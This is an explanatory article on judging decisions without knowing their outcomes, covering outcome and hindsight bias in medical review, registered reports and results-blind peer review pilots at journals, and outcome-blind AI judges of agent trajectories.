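# Judging decisions without seeing how they turned out: registered reports, blinded case review and AI judges

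## What does it mean to judge a decision without knowing its result?

Outcome-blind evaluation means judging a decision, a plan or a piece of work without knowing how it turned out, either because someone has withheld the result from the judge or because there is no result yet. Some scientific journals do this with registered reports, which they accept before the researchers have collected any data. Some medical reviewers do it when they rate a patient's care from a record with the ending removed, and researchers have begun to try it on the work of AI systems. They do this because people who know how a decision turned out tend to let the result influence their judgment of it, even when luck alone determined that result.

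A patient comes to a general practice short of breath. The trainee doctor assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, without considering or testing for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The patient recovers. A second patient with the same symptoms gets the same prescription for the same reasons, but does have a clot, and deteriorates. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam judged cases like these. Each of six fictitious cases had two versions that differed only at the end, and each supervisor read three cases with a good ending and three with a bad one. Supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch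 pass mark is 6, so a bad outcome turned the average score for the same work from a pass into a fail.

The trainee's reasoning was faulty both times, so a supervisor could have failed both cases or passed both, depending on how strict they were, but the gap between the two judgments is hard to defend. The supervisors' written comments show a similar gap. They made 2.35 critical points on average about a case that ended badly and 1.80 about a case that ended well, even though about 97 percent of all their points, critical or not, concerned the diagnostic steps rather than what happened to the patient.

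### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias is rating a decision better or worse because of its result, beyond what the result reveals about the decision. Hindsight bias is overestimating, once the result is known, how foreseeable it was. Suppose a trainee doctor's patient develops a blood clot. A supervisor who still thinks the clot was a remote possibility, but marks the trainee down because it happened, shows only outcome bias. If the supervisor now feels that anyone would have seen the clot coming, that is hindsight bias, and it will probably lead to a lower mark too.

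*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, reprinted from 1975) is the classic demonstration of hindsight bias. Students read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible endings. Some students read only the account. Others also read a sentence saying which ending had happened, though the sentence was usually false. Reading that an ending had happened raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, the estimated chance of a British victory was 34 percent among students who read only the account and 57 percent among those told it had happened. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as if they had not, and they still overestimated what they would have known without it.

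FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether a decision's outcome affects how people judge it. They stated the odds so that the outcome would not influence the ratings by changing people's estimates of those odds. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain can have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although both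 versions stated the 8 percent risk.

Twenty students is a small sample, and each of them saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people who each saw only one ending. The gap was larger, with ratings of 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Even the 44 participants who had said that the outcome should not count showed a gap, with ratings of 1.71 and 0.96. This group was small because most participants thought that the outcome *should* count.

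Outside the laboratory nobody states the odds, and outcome bias and hindsight bias can shift a judgment in the same direction. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured both in 191 Dutch doctors, most of them in emergency medicine. In a case of abdominal pain, 84 percent of the doctors who read no outcome rated the care adequate, compared with 88 percent when the outcome was good and 44 percent when it was bad. The doctors' estimates of the likelihood of a bad outcome also rose, from 15 percent when they read no outcome to 32 percent when they read a bad one. Some of the harsher verdicts may therefore have come from hindsight bias, but the study doesn't show how many. AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011) summarises an older experiment that found a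 similar pattern among anaesthetists.

### How much does a bad result prove?

The people who told Aiyer and colleagues that outcomes should count were partly right, at least about ordinary life. Careless work goes wrong more often than careful work, so a bad result is some evidence of carelessness. Baron and Hershey write that when the outcome is all anyone knows, it is reasonable to suspect that a bad one came from a bad decision. However, a single result usually provides little evidence about how good the decision was.

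An invented hospital makes this concrete. Suppose that one case in five receives unsound care, that unsound care harms 20 percent of patients, and that sound care, medicine being what it is, harms 10 percent. Out of 1,000 patients:

| | Harmed | Unharmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound care | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Sound care | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Before learning the result, a reviewer should put the probability of unsound care at 20 percent. Learning that the patient was harmed should raise it to 33 percent (40 out of 120), and learning that the patient was not harmed should lower it to about 18 percent (160 out of 880). Harm is therefore evidence of unsound care, and its absence is weaker evidence of sound care, but neither comes close to settling the question. A reviewer who condemned every harmful case because of the harm would be wrong two times out of three,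 and would also miss 160 of the 200 patients who received unsound care. For harm alone to make unsound care the likelier explanation, unsound care would have to harm more than 40 percent of patients, over four times the rate for sound care.

Outcomes may reveal even less about the quality of real care than they do in the invented hospital. *Comparative indicators for cancer network management in England* cites a review in which Lilford and colleagues concluded that the link between the quality of clinical care and its outcomes is often weak or absent.

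Knowing the ending made a much larger difference among the doctors in Plaum and colleagues' abdominal pain case than it did for the reviewer in the invented hospital. Of the doctors who read no ending, 16 percent thought the care inadequate, close to the 20 percent in the invented hospital. Of those who read the bad ending, 56 percent did. The comparison is loose, because these are shares of doctors and not a single doctor's estimate of probability. But the reviewer who goes from 20 to 33 percent knows only that the case ended in harm, while the doctors had a description of the whole case, which should have made the ending matter less.

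### When hiding the result loses nothing

How much less depends on the record. Suppose that the reviewer knows everything relevant about the decision: what the doctor saw, what the doctor knew about the risks, which options there were, and why the doctor chose as they did. Then the result has nothing to add, and the reviewer's opinion should be the same with it as without it:

P(quality | record, result) = P(quality | record)

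Once a reviewer knows the record, learning the result doesn't change the probability that the decision was sound if, among cases with the same record, harm is just as common after sound decisions as after unsound ones. In that case, hiding the result loses no information about the decision's quality, and it protects the reviewer from reading too much into the result.

Economists know the idea from the theory of pay. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, a Nobel lecture, sets out what is called the informativeness principle. An employer who cannot observe an employee's effort *e* already has one signal of it, *x*, and wonders whether pay should also depend on another signal, *y*. It should only if *y* carries information about *e* that *x* does not. The signal *y* is worthless for this purpose when the joint probability of the signals splits into two factors:

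f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

Effort, *e*, appears only in the first factor. Once *x* is fixed, the probability of *y* is the same whatever the employee did, so observing *y* cannot change a belief about *e*. If *x* is the record, *y* the result and *e* the quality of the decision, this is the condition above. Holmström's example is burglary insurance. Good locks make a break-in less likely, so a break-in is evidence about the locks, and it makes sense for the customer to pay a fixed part of the loss. But if the locks don't affect how much burglars take once they are inside, the size of the loss is no further evidence about the customer's precautions, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large it is.

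*Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) describes a laboratory game in which one player, the agent, spends money to improve the chance that another player, the principal, wins a prize. A random draw then decides whether the principal wins. The principal sees exactly how much the agent spent and can pay to punish the agent. Once the principal knows the spending, the result reflects only luck, so it should not affect the punishment. Yet principals punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in spending of 1.4 standard deviations. When the experimenters hid the result until after the punishment, punishments responded twice as strongly to spending. Hiding the result improved the principals' judgment without withholding any relevant information. But when principals could choose, nearly 90 percent looked at the result first if looking was free.

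Medical records are rarely as complete as the principal's view in that game. A surgeon may nick a blood vessel and not notice or mention it, leaving an operation note that records no problem. Among patients with such notes, bleeding is more common where there was a nick, so bleeding is evidence of a nick that the note leaves out. If 5 percent of these notes conceal a slip, and a slip doubles the risk of harm from 10 to 20 percent, then learning that the patient was harmed raises the probability of a slip from 5 to about 9.5 percent. The equation no longer holds, and a reviewer who never learns of the harm loses a little information. Baron and Hershey call what only the decision maker knew "actor information", and they add that outcomes are most useful when there is a lot of it, above all when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators.

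We can also learn something about the world from a result without learning whether the decision was good. In Baron and Hershey's example, a player who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition has reason to expect more red cards, and so to choose differently next time. Drawing a red card from an ordinary shuffled deck gives no such reason. In both cases, the colour of the card has no bearing on whether the bet was sensible when the player made it. Similarly, a hospital has to count the deaths to find out whether an operation is worth offering, but whether a surgeon was right to offer it last spring depends on what surgeons knew then.

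### Three ways to be outcome-blind

The surest way to keep a result from a judge is to ask for the judgment before the result exists. Referees of a registered report review the question and method before there are any findings to leak. But this means they can judge only the plan, not how well the researchers carry it out.

More often the result already exists and someone has to withhold it, for instance by removing the last pages of a patient's file. The reviewer can then judge what the doctor did, and the organisers can reveal the result later. But the reviewer may still be able to work out the result from the rest of the file.

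A judge can also replace the result with an expected value, the average result that a decision of that kind should bring. A chess program, for example, can score a move by how much it raised or lowered the player's chances of winning, regardless of who won. The judge may know the actual result, because the calculation doesn't use it. The judgment then depends entirely on the model that supplies the average.

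Outcome-blind evaluation shows the evaluator a decision but hides its result. This differs from what people usually mean by blinding in a clinical trial, where the patient, or the person who measures the patient's progress, does not know who received the drug and who received the placebo. The result of the treatment is not hidden, because the purpose of the trial is to measure it.

The same choices arise with an AI judge, which is a language model asked to rate the work of a person or another AI system. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), developers use such judges to score model outputs, moderate content and arbitrate between AI systems. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Its trajectory is the full record of those steps, including its reasoning, tool calls and what the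 tools returned.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's trajectory, the record of its steps, from the outcome. An agent may end its trajectory with the words "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. An outcome-blind AI judge reads the trajectory without being told whether the reservation exists. In the experiments of *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026), for example, an agent receives five tools and a software project with an unfixed bug, and AI judges score its trajectory without being told how the attempt ended. Software logs the agent's steps automatically, so unrecorded mistakes, a problem in medical review, should be rarer here. But the log also contains whatever the tools returned, and a single line of test output can reveal the result.

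## How does a journal accept a study before its results are known?

Referees review a registered report twice. At Stage 1, before there are any results, they review the plan, and if they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the findings. At Stage 2, once the results are in, they review the full paper, mainly to check that the researchers kept to the plan. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that promotes the format, says on its *Registered Reports* web page that a journal's policy must require peer review before anyone observes the outcomes and must not allow the journal to withdraw its promise because of them.

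### Stage 1: reviewing the plan

Suppose two psychologists want to know whether an afternoon nap helps people remember what they have just learned. They plan to have 200 volunteers learn 60 pairs of words. Half the volunteers will then nap for an hour while the other half watch a film, and everyone will take a memory test in the evening. The psychologists predict that the nappers will remember more.

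Researchers testing whether naps work would normally run the experiment, write it up and submit it, so the referees would know the result. For a registered report, they submit only the introduction, method, analysis plan and any pilot results before running the experiment. They also confirm that they have the funding and ethical approval to start promptly.

Peer Community in Registered Reports (PCI Registered Reports) is a platform that reviews such plans independently of any journal, and its criteria are a good guide to how referees judge them. Referees ask whether the question is scientifically valid, whether the hypothesis is plausible, and whether the method and analysis are sound and feasible. The plan must be detailed enough for other researchers to repeat the study and for readers to notice any later change to the analysis. PCI Registered Reports tells referees to ignore how new or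 important the question is, but many journals consider this. An editor who rejects a plan because its question seems unimportant is still outcome-blind, since nobody knows the results yet.

One referee points out that the film is full of new words, which might interfere with the ones the volunteers have just learned. If the nappers did better, the film could be the reason. The psychologists replace it with an hour of quiet rest. Another referee asks what will happen to volunteers who lie down but don't fall asleep. The referee wants to prevent the psychologists from waiting to see whether leaving these volunteers out helps, so the plan now says that they stay in the main analysis. A plan can also contain branches, such as one statistical test if the scores are roughly symmetrical and another if they are not.

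Real reviews are similarly detailed. PCI Registered Reports approved a plan to test whether being in a group makes young herring gulls less afraid of unfamiliar objects. During two rounds of revision, the researchers worked out how to reach their planned sample size if some of the chicks turned out to belong to another species.

The referees also want more volunteers. The psychologists have decided that the smallest benefit worth detecting is 0.4 standard deviations. With 200 people, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit of that size, at the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm if naps do nothing. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, by Binney, Smith and colleagues (2025), the psychology journal *Cortex* requires a 90 percent chance of detection and a 2 percent risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

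n = 2 × (2.33 + 1.28)² / 0.4² ≈ 163

where 2.33 corresponds to the 2 percent risk and 1.28 to the 90 percent chance. At a journal with these standards, the psychologists would need about 330 volunteers.

### Could the experiment have found an effect?

If people who napped and people who rested remember equally well, either naps don't help or the experiment couldn't have shown that they do. For example, the memory test might be so hard that everyone scores close to zero, or so easy that everyone gets nearly full marks. Referees therefore ask for outcome-neutral checks, which show whether the experiment could have detected an effect.

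The psychologists add two checks. The average score has to fall between 20 and 80 percent. The volunteers will also study some word pairs twice, and they have to remember those better than pairs they study once. Repetition is well known to help memory, so a test that misses its effect can't be trusted to detect the effect of a nap. This kind of check is called a positive control. PCI Registered Reports gives another example, a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth.

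The researchers must choose these checks before they know the results, and passing them must not depend on whether the main hypothesis is true. If the journal required the nappers to do better on the easiest words, for example, it would be rejecting studies because naps didn't work.

The referees are now satisfied, so the journal gives the psychologists in-principle acceptance, which commits it to publishing the study if they follow the approved plan. The dated plan then goes into a public repository, although the psychologists may be able to keep it private until they finish.

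### Stage 2: reviewing the finished paper

Halfway through the experiment, the manufacturer of the sleep trackers stops selling them. The psychologists ask the editor whether they can switch to another model. The editor agrees, and the psychologists report the change in the paper. If they wanted to alter the experiment substantially, they would have to go back to Stage 1.

The nappers turn out to remember no more than the resters, and both outcome-neutral checks succeed. The psychologists add results and a discussion to the text that the referees have already approved. They can change the method to the past tense and correct factual errors, but they can't change the hypothesis, and they have to report every analysis in the plan.

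They also notice that volunteers over 50 did remember more after a nap. They can report this, but only under a heading such as "Exploratory analyses", and it can't be the sole basis for their conclusions. The label matters because false alarms become more likely as researchers check more subgroups. If naps do nothing and the psychologists compare nappers with resters in 20 separate subgroups, each with a 2 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33 percent. The finding about older people may be real, but confirming it would take a new study.

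The journal can still refuse the paper if an important quality check failed, if the psychologists departed from the plan without permission, if they insist on conclusions that the data don't support, or if the paper has serious problems of clarity that they can't fix. But under PCI Registered Reports' *Guide for Reviewers*, an editor may not reject a paper because of its main results or because of new concerns about the method. Binney and colleagues describe rejection at Stage 2 as practically unheard of.

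The ban on new objections to the method stops a referee who dislikes the result from finding fault with the experiment. It also means the journal has to publish a study even if everyone overlooked a real flaw at Stage 1. PCI Registered Reports makes a narrow exception for a planned analysis that turns out to make no sense. If the authors, referees and editor all agree, the authors can leave out that analysis's results, but they have to say so and explain why.

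In practice, a null result does not prevent approval. Elsherif and colleagues tried to replicate a 2008 finding that lonely people are more likely to attribute human qualities to things like gadgets. They found no reliable evidence of the effect, and PCI Registered Reports approved their paper in 2024 after one round of Stage 2 review.

### Registered reports, results-blind review and preregistration

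Without any of these safeguards, journals might reject the nap study because naps didn't work, or the psychologists might expect rejection and never submit it. They might also try one analysis after another until naps seemed to help, which researchers call p-hacking. Or they might rewrite the introduction to say they had expected a benefit in older people all along.

Preregistration alone wouldn't stop them, but it would make some of this easier to detect. The psychologists would file a dated plan in a repository such as the Open Science Framework, and a reader could compare it with the published paper. However, no referee would have reviewed the plan, and no journal would have promised to publish the results. Binney and colleagues write that few if any journals require referees to check a preregistration. AsPredicted, another repository, lets researchers keep their plans private indefinitely.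 Some journals review the plan and publish it as a separate article, but they generally don't promise to publish the findings either.

In results-blind review, the psychologists would finish the study and then submit the paper without its results and discussion. The editors and referees couldn't favour a positive finding, because they wouldn't know whether there was one. But the psychologists would know, so they could submit a paper about naps in older people because the results supported that hypothesis, and a referee who saw only the introduction and method might not be able to tell. It would also be too late to replace the film. If the psychologists had also preregistered the study, the referees could at least compare the paper with the original plan.

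| | Registered report | Results-blind review | Preregistration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals prefer positive findings | Prevents this | Prevents this | Does not prevent this |
| Researchers never submit null findings | Discourages this | May discourage this | Leaves a trace if the plan is public |
| Researchers select the analyses that worked | Prevents this in the planned analyses and labels the others | Does not prevent this | Lets readers detect this if they compare plan and paper |
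| Researchers write the hypothesis after seeing the results | Prevents this | Does not prevent this | Lets readers detect this if they compare plan and paper |
| Referees can improve the design | Yes | No | No |

Registered reports offer the most protection, but researchers can get around them. If the naps had produced a spectacular result, the psychologists could have withdrawn the paper and sent it to a more prestigious journal. The Center for Open Science concedes that nothing prevents this, though many journals would publish a notice of the withdrawal with the abstract of the plan. Dishonest researchers could also run the experiment first and submit the plan afterwards. They would have to lie about when they collected the data, and if a referee asked them to replace the film, their data would no longer match the plan.

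### How the format spread

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that journals evaluate research by its procedures alone. In the 1970s another psychologist, Michael Mahoney, proposed that referees judge papers on their relevance and method. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* was the first journal to try something like a registered report. It offered the format from 1976 to 1992, but few scientists outside that fringe field noticed.

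Medicine instead adopted trial registration, which came with no promise of publication. A 1997 US law required researchers to register certain clinical trials, and by 2005 leading medical journals would publish only registered trials. The modern registered report, which combines review of the study plan with a promise of publication, began at *Cortex* in 2013, and *Perspectives on Psychological Science* introduced it at about the same time.

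*Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports* (Hardwicke and Ioannidis, 2018) counted 91 journals that had adopted the format and 91 completed reports in print by February 2018. Six years after the format launched at *Cortex*, Chambers (2020) counted 215 journals and about 300 completed reports. The Center for Open Science now counts over 300 journals, including some that have used the format only for a single special issue. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* counted only journals that offer the format as a regular option and found 278 in July 2023, a tiny share of all academic journals.

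In June 2026 *Nature* opened registered reports to every discipline it covers (*Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, 2026). It had previously accepted them only in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences, and mostly for studies that tested a hypothesis. It now also considers other work, such as large-scale data collection and comparisons of methods.

Researchers had published 591 registered reports by 2021, but there seems to be no reliable current figure. Krenzer, of Duke University, is helping to build a database because published registered reports are still hard to find systematically. Publishers also define the term differently. JMIR, which publishes digital health journals, lists 672 completed papers on its *Registered Report* page, but it says only that researchers should "ideally" publish their plan before they collect data.

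A journal that offers registered reports may not receive many. Hardwicke and Ioannidis heard from 29 journals, which had received 334 plans in total, an average of about 12 each. Even at *Cortex*, registered reports made up only about 10 percent of the research articles accepted from 2018 to 2022, according to Binney and colleagues.

### Review without a journal

Researchers can have a registered report reviewed before approaching a journal. They post their plan in an online repository and submit it to PCI Registered Reports, a free platform run by researchers. An editor, whom the platform calls a recommender, finds referees and decides whether to approve the plan. Once the study is finished, the researchers post the full paper for another review. If the recommender approves it, PCI Registered Reports publishes a recommendation with the reviews. By about mid-2024, its website listed 211 recommendations,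 some for plans and some for completed papers.

Researchers can book a review at PCI Registered Reports at least six weeks ahead by sending a one-page summary, then write the full plan while they wait. They can also get approval for one large plan that will lead to several papers. The platform also considers studies of existing data, with extra precautions if the researchers have seen some of it.

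The approved paper is already public, so publishing it in a journal is optional. PCI Registered Reports' *List of PCI RR-friendly journals* names 35 journals, including *Cortex*, that will accept the paper without further peer review, provided it meets their conditions on matters such as subject and statistical standards.

The researchers can wait until they know their results before choosing a journal. They can also try one that isn't on the list, where an editor may well care what they found. The findings can therefore influence where the paper appears, but not whether PCI Registered Reports approves it.

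## What did journals learn when they tried results-blind review?

Several journals have tried results-blind review and published accounts of it. *BMC Psychology* and a group of management journals hid the findings of finished studies. *Comparative Political Studies* accepted both finished studies and study plans. The *Journal of Development Economics* and the *Journal of Accounting Research* reviewed only plans, so they were trying registered reports, though the economics journal called its version "pre-results review".

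The journals had reason to think that results sway referees. In 1977 Mahoney gave referees versions of a manuscript with the same introduction and method but different findings. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (Button, Bal and colleagues, 2016) reports that referees rated manuscripts with positive results nearly twice as highly as those with negative results, even on the quality of the method.

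### A special issue in political science

In 2014 four political scientists invited papers for a special issue of *Comparative Political Studies*. No editor or referee would see any results until the decisions were final. *Can Results-Free Review Reduce Publication Bias?* (Findley, Jensen and colleagues, 2016), the guest editors' own account, reports that they received 19 manuscripts, including nine plans for studies that had not begun. One author withdrew, and the guest editors rejected eight manuscripts without review, often because they were too vague or contained no original research. They sent the other ten to referees and accepted three.

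Two of the three were plans, and the third had data that its authors had collected but not analysed. The special issue is therefore weak evidence about papers whose authors know the results but whose referees don't.

One of the accepted studies tested whether images of authoritarian rulers increase support for the government in the United Arab Emirates, and found no evidence that they do. Another found that Brazilian auditors punish law-breaking politicians more when institutions shield the auditors from political interference. The third examined how a Polish protest movement's tactics affect public support for negotiating with it. In Retraction Watch's *We’re blinded by positive results. So what if we removed them?*, Findley described the results of one study as null and those of a second as partly null, and took this as a sign that wider use of the format would lead to more published null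 results.

The guest editors had worried that authors would list so many hypotheses that one was bound to succeed. Some did, but the referees noticed and objected. The referees concentrated on whether the theory made sense and whether the study would really test it. For every project with fieldwork, they also asked whether the researchers knew the country well enough. Both the guest editors and the journal's regular editors thought these reviews were better than usual. But both groups knew which reviews came from the experiment, and the guest editors had designed it.

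Referees were also slightly more willing to take part. They declined 16 of 43 invitations, or 37 percent, compared with the journal's usual 47 percent. The difference is only about four refusals, which could easily be chance.

### What would a null result mean?

The referees struggled most with the possibility that a study would find nothing. As with the nap experiment, a null result means little if the study could easily have missed a real effect, and Button and colleagues point out that psychologists often run studies with only a 20 percent chance of detecting one. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, such a study finds nothing 95 percent of the time if there is no effect, and 80 percent of the time if there is one. A reader who thought the two equally likely should put the probability of no effect at only 54 percent after a null result:

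0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54

If the study had a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect, the same null result would raise the probability to about 90 percent. Referees can check a study's chance of detecting an effect without seeing any results.

But a null result from a strong study can still be dull. The political scientists' referees repeatedly asked whether a null finding would advance the debate. For many of the rejected papers, and one of the accepted ones, they thought it wouldn't. Sometimes they had never believed the theory, so evidence against it would teach them nothing. Sometimes they thought a simpler explanation was better, or that the experiment was too far removed from the theory to count against it.

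Referees still thought about the results when they couldn't see them. They imagined a null result and asked whether it would be worth publishing, which could lead them to reject a study that would have found an effect. Under this kind of review, a researcher would do better to choose a question on which two established theories disagree, because any answer is then interesting, than to test a completely new theory, which is harder to defend.

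The guest editors disagreed about whether this would be bad. Some welcomed steady testing of existing ideas, while others feared that it would discourage ambitious work on problems such as inequality and migration. In interviews with The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, they said they would like more journals to offer results-blind review as an option, but suspected that requiring it would make social science more uniform. They had invited qualitative studies but received none. The journal's reputation for statistical work may partly explain this, but historians and ethnographers also often develop a theory while studying the evidence, so they can't easily describe a project with the evidence removed.

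The researchers who ran the Emirates study told the blog that the promise of publication had been liberating and that, as junior academics, they were relieved to have it when their experiment found nothing. The referees had also improved the design while there was still time to change it. But the researchers felt bound to the approved plan even when they thought of improvements, and delays in the fieldwork nearly made them miss the journal's deadline.

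The journal's regular editors, Ben Ansell and David Samuels, were unconvinced and said they were unlikely to repeat the experiment. They objected that researchers who had finished a study could rewrite its design to suit the findings, and that referees couldn't ask for further analyses before the journal had committed to publishing. They also argued that much influential research is valuable because its results challenge earlier findings. A journal that picks surprising findings may please its readers, but anyone who then combines the findings of many such journals will overestimate the effects.

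### The randomised trial that *BMC Psychology* planned

In 2016, BioMed Central announced a randomized trial of results-blind review at its journal *BMC Psychology*. The journal would review papers from the first ten authors to volunteer without seeing their results, then randomly assign later volunteers to results-blind or ordinary review. The researchers planned to compare how many of the accepted papers in each group reported positive, unclear or null findings, and how good their methods were.

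*Feasibility of a Randomized Controlled Trial Comparing Results-Blind Peer Review* (Button, Clark and colleagues) describes the preliminary phase, which had no comparison group and by then had a target of 20 papers. Of the first 50 papers submitted after December 1, 2016, 14 entered the pilot. The average time to a first decision was 46 days, compared with 82 for the journal's ordinary submissions. But that average covered only the six papers that had received a decision. The other eight were still waiting, so the true figure was probably higher.

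The first paper to complete the process came from researchers at Cambridge who found no support for their hypotheses. They told BioMed Central they chose results-blind review because they knew about the bias against null results. They liked the experience, but warned that without a formal evaluation the format might give false reassurance. The associate editor, Koula Asimakopoulou, found it easier to focus on the method but felt that half the paper was missing. At first she also worried that a poor analysis might follow a good method section.

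BMC Psychology ended the pilot in 2020 and no longer offers results-blind review. It seems never to have run the randomised trial, or at least never to have published it.

### Economists review plans

The *Journal of Development Economics* began reviewing plans in March 2018. Foster, Karlan and colleagues report in *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics* that by July 2019 it had received 46. The editors had accepted five, rejected 25 and not yet decided on 16. They had accepted about 17 percent of the plans they had decided on, compared with 6 to 8 percent of ordinary submissions. Depending on their decisions about the remaining 16, the overall acceptance rate could end up anywhere from 11 to 46 percent.

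Decisions took 70 days on average, against 77 for ordinary papers, though this too leaves out the plans still under review. The five accepted plans took 136 days, including time for revisions. Such a wait can hold up the research itself, whereas for an ordinary paper it only delays publication. The editors advise researchers to submit at least three months before they collect their main data, and ideally six months to a year.

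Referees and editors often found plans hard to judge. Foster and colleagues, who edit the journal, see this as a strength of the format, because referees and editors had come to rely too much on tables of results. Nearly all of the 12 authors interviewed said the process had improved their research, and one noticed that the referees' reports were shorter and more constructive than usual.

The editors had also hoped that a guarantee of publication would encourage riskier projects, but saw little sign of it. The format seemed to suit randomised experiments best, much as it had in political science. About 80 percent of papers in top economics journals are observational studies, and the journal had not yet tested the format on those.

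Some of the usual rules for registered reports were impractical for fieldwork in poor countries, where a change in government policy can disrupt even a careful plan. The editors expected to allow more departures from the plan than psychology journals do, if researchers explained them. They also withheld some details of one accepted plan from the public, because participants who read them might have behaved differently.

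The Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS) helped the *Journal of Development Economics* run a pilot of pre-results review. By July 2019 nobody had submitted a finished paper. BITSS's *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics* gives November 2019 as the end of the pilot and lists the format as a permanent option.

### Do researchers stop too early?

Foster and colleagues wondered whether authors with a guaranteed publication would lose interest in exploring their data further. Something similar seems to have happened at the *Journal of Accounting Research*, which reviewed research plans for its 2017 conference. The journal required authors to collect at least some new data, so that they could credibly say they didn't know the results.

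*No System Is Perfect* (Bloomfield, Rennekamp and Steenhoven, 2018) reports that researchers submitted 71 plans and the editors accepted eight, all after at least two rounds of revision. Researchers whose plans were accepted put more effort than usual into planning and collecting data, with larger samples and more measurements gathered by hand, but less than usual into the work that followed once they knew their results. Bloomfield and colleagues thought most of the papers could have been more thorough and better focused, but the researchers had little reason to keep working on a paper that the journal had already accepted.

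The papers also reported weaker results than accounting journals usually publish. For one of them, Bernard, Cade and Hodge tested whether owning a little of a company's stock makes people buy more of its products. They found little evidence that it does, according to an abstract listed by SUFE, a university in Shanghai. Bloomfield and colleagues think several of the conference papers would have looked more impressive if researchers had been free to choose which analyses to emphasise. That is plausible, but the journal had also asked for research with riskier outcomes, which would produce weaker results under any kind of review.

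If accounting researchers do less work after their results are in, the loss to the field depends on what that work would have been. Bloomfield and colleagues asked researchers with recent accounting papers about this kind of work and received nearly 300 replies. Respondents thought that collecting more data and removing unusual observations usually improved a paper. They worried most about selective reporting of measures and analyses. Gelman (2018), in *No System is Perfect*, reproduces some of their stories. One professor had run an experiment as a doctoral student that worked under one condition and failed under another, and had reported only the first on the advice of the dissertation committee. Another described a referee who proposed a different theory, which explained a paper's mixed results much better than the original one. A registered report would have made the failed condition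 public, but it would also have made it harder to rebuild the other paper around the referee's theory.

Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that the format is a useful supplement to ordinary review but probably can't replace it. They recommended that authors get more outside advice before acceptance and revise more after they have their results. The Journal of Accounting Research's *Request for Registered Reports* (2023) announced a third conference for 2024, with an early meeting where authors could get feedback, and said the journal would accept such proposals every three years.

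### Ten management journals

In January 2016, the editors of ten journals in management and work psychology promised to publish sound research even if it found no effect, according to Social Science Space's *Business Journals Say They Will Publish ‘Null’ Results* (2016). Their letter, published in Journal of Business and Psychology's *Other Journals Involved in this Joint Initiative and announcement*, invited researchers to submit finished studies without the results. Each journal would run the scheme in its own way, alongside ordinary review.

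The *Journal of Vocational Behavior* was one of the ten. In *Results masked review*, Wood (2017), who worked for the journal's publisher, says that referees spent about as long on results-masked papers as on ordinary ones, seeing each paper more often but in smaller parts. Wood doesn't say how many authors used the option, how many papers the journal accepted or how many of those reported null findings, so readers can't tell whether the scheme changed anything.

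The Journal of Business and Psychology found a partial solution to the problem of exploratory research. Researchers submitting a paper with several studies can show referees the results of the first study and hide the later results. Referees can then see where a hypothesis came from and still judge how it was tested without knowing the outcome.

Interest in the idea went beyond the editors who had signed the letter. *Results-blind review* (Woznyj, Grenier and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 203 editorial board members in the organisational sciences and found them open to it but somewhat hesitant about putting it into practice.

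### Why the pilots can't show an effect on publication bias

In pilots at political science, psychology, economics and accounting journals, referees or editors found it harder to judge a study without its results. Many of them also paid more attention to the question and the method. Authors mostly liked the experience, although the most enthusiastic tended to be those whose papers had been accepted. None of the pilots had a comparison group that could show whether results-blind review brings more null findings into print.

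Counting the null findings that appear under results-blind review can be badly misleading, because authors with null findings have the most to gain from choosing it, as the Cambridge researchers did. Suppose that a journal receives 100 finished papers, half with positive findings and half with null ones. If 40 percent of authors with null findings choose results-blind review, but only 10 percent of the others do, 20 null papers and five positive ones will be reviewed that way. Suppose also that the referees are unbiased and accept the same proportion of papers of every kind. Then 80 percent of the papers published after results-blind review will report null findings, compared with 40 percent of the rest. Results-blind review will seem to have doubled the share of null findings, but the difference will be entirely due to which authors chose it.

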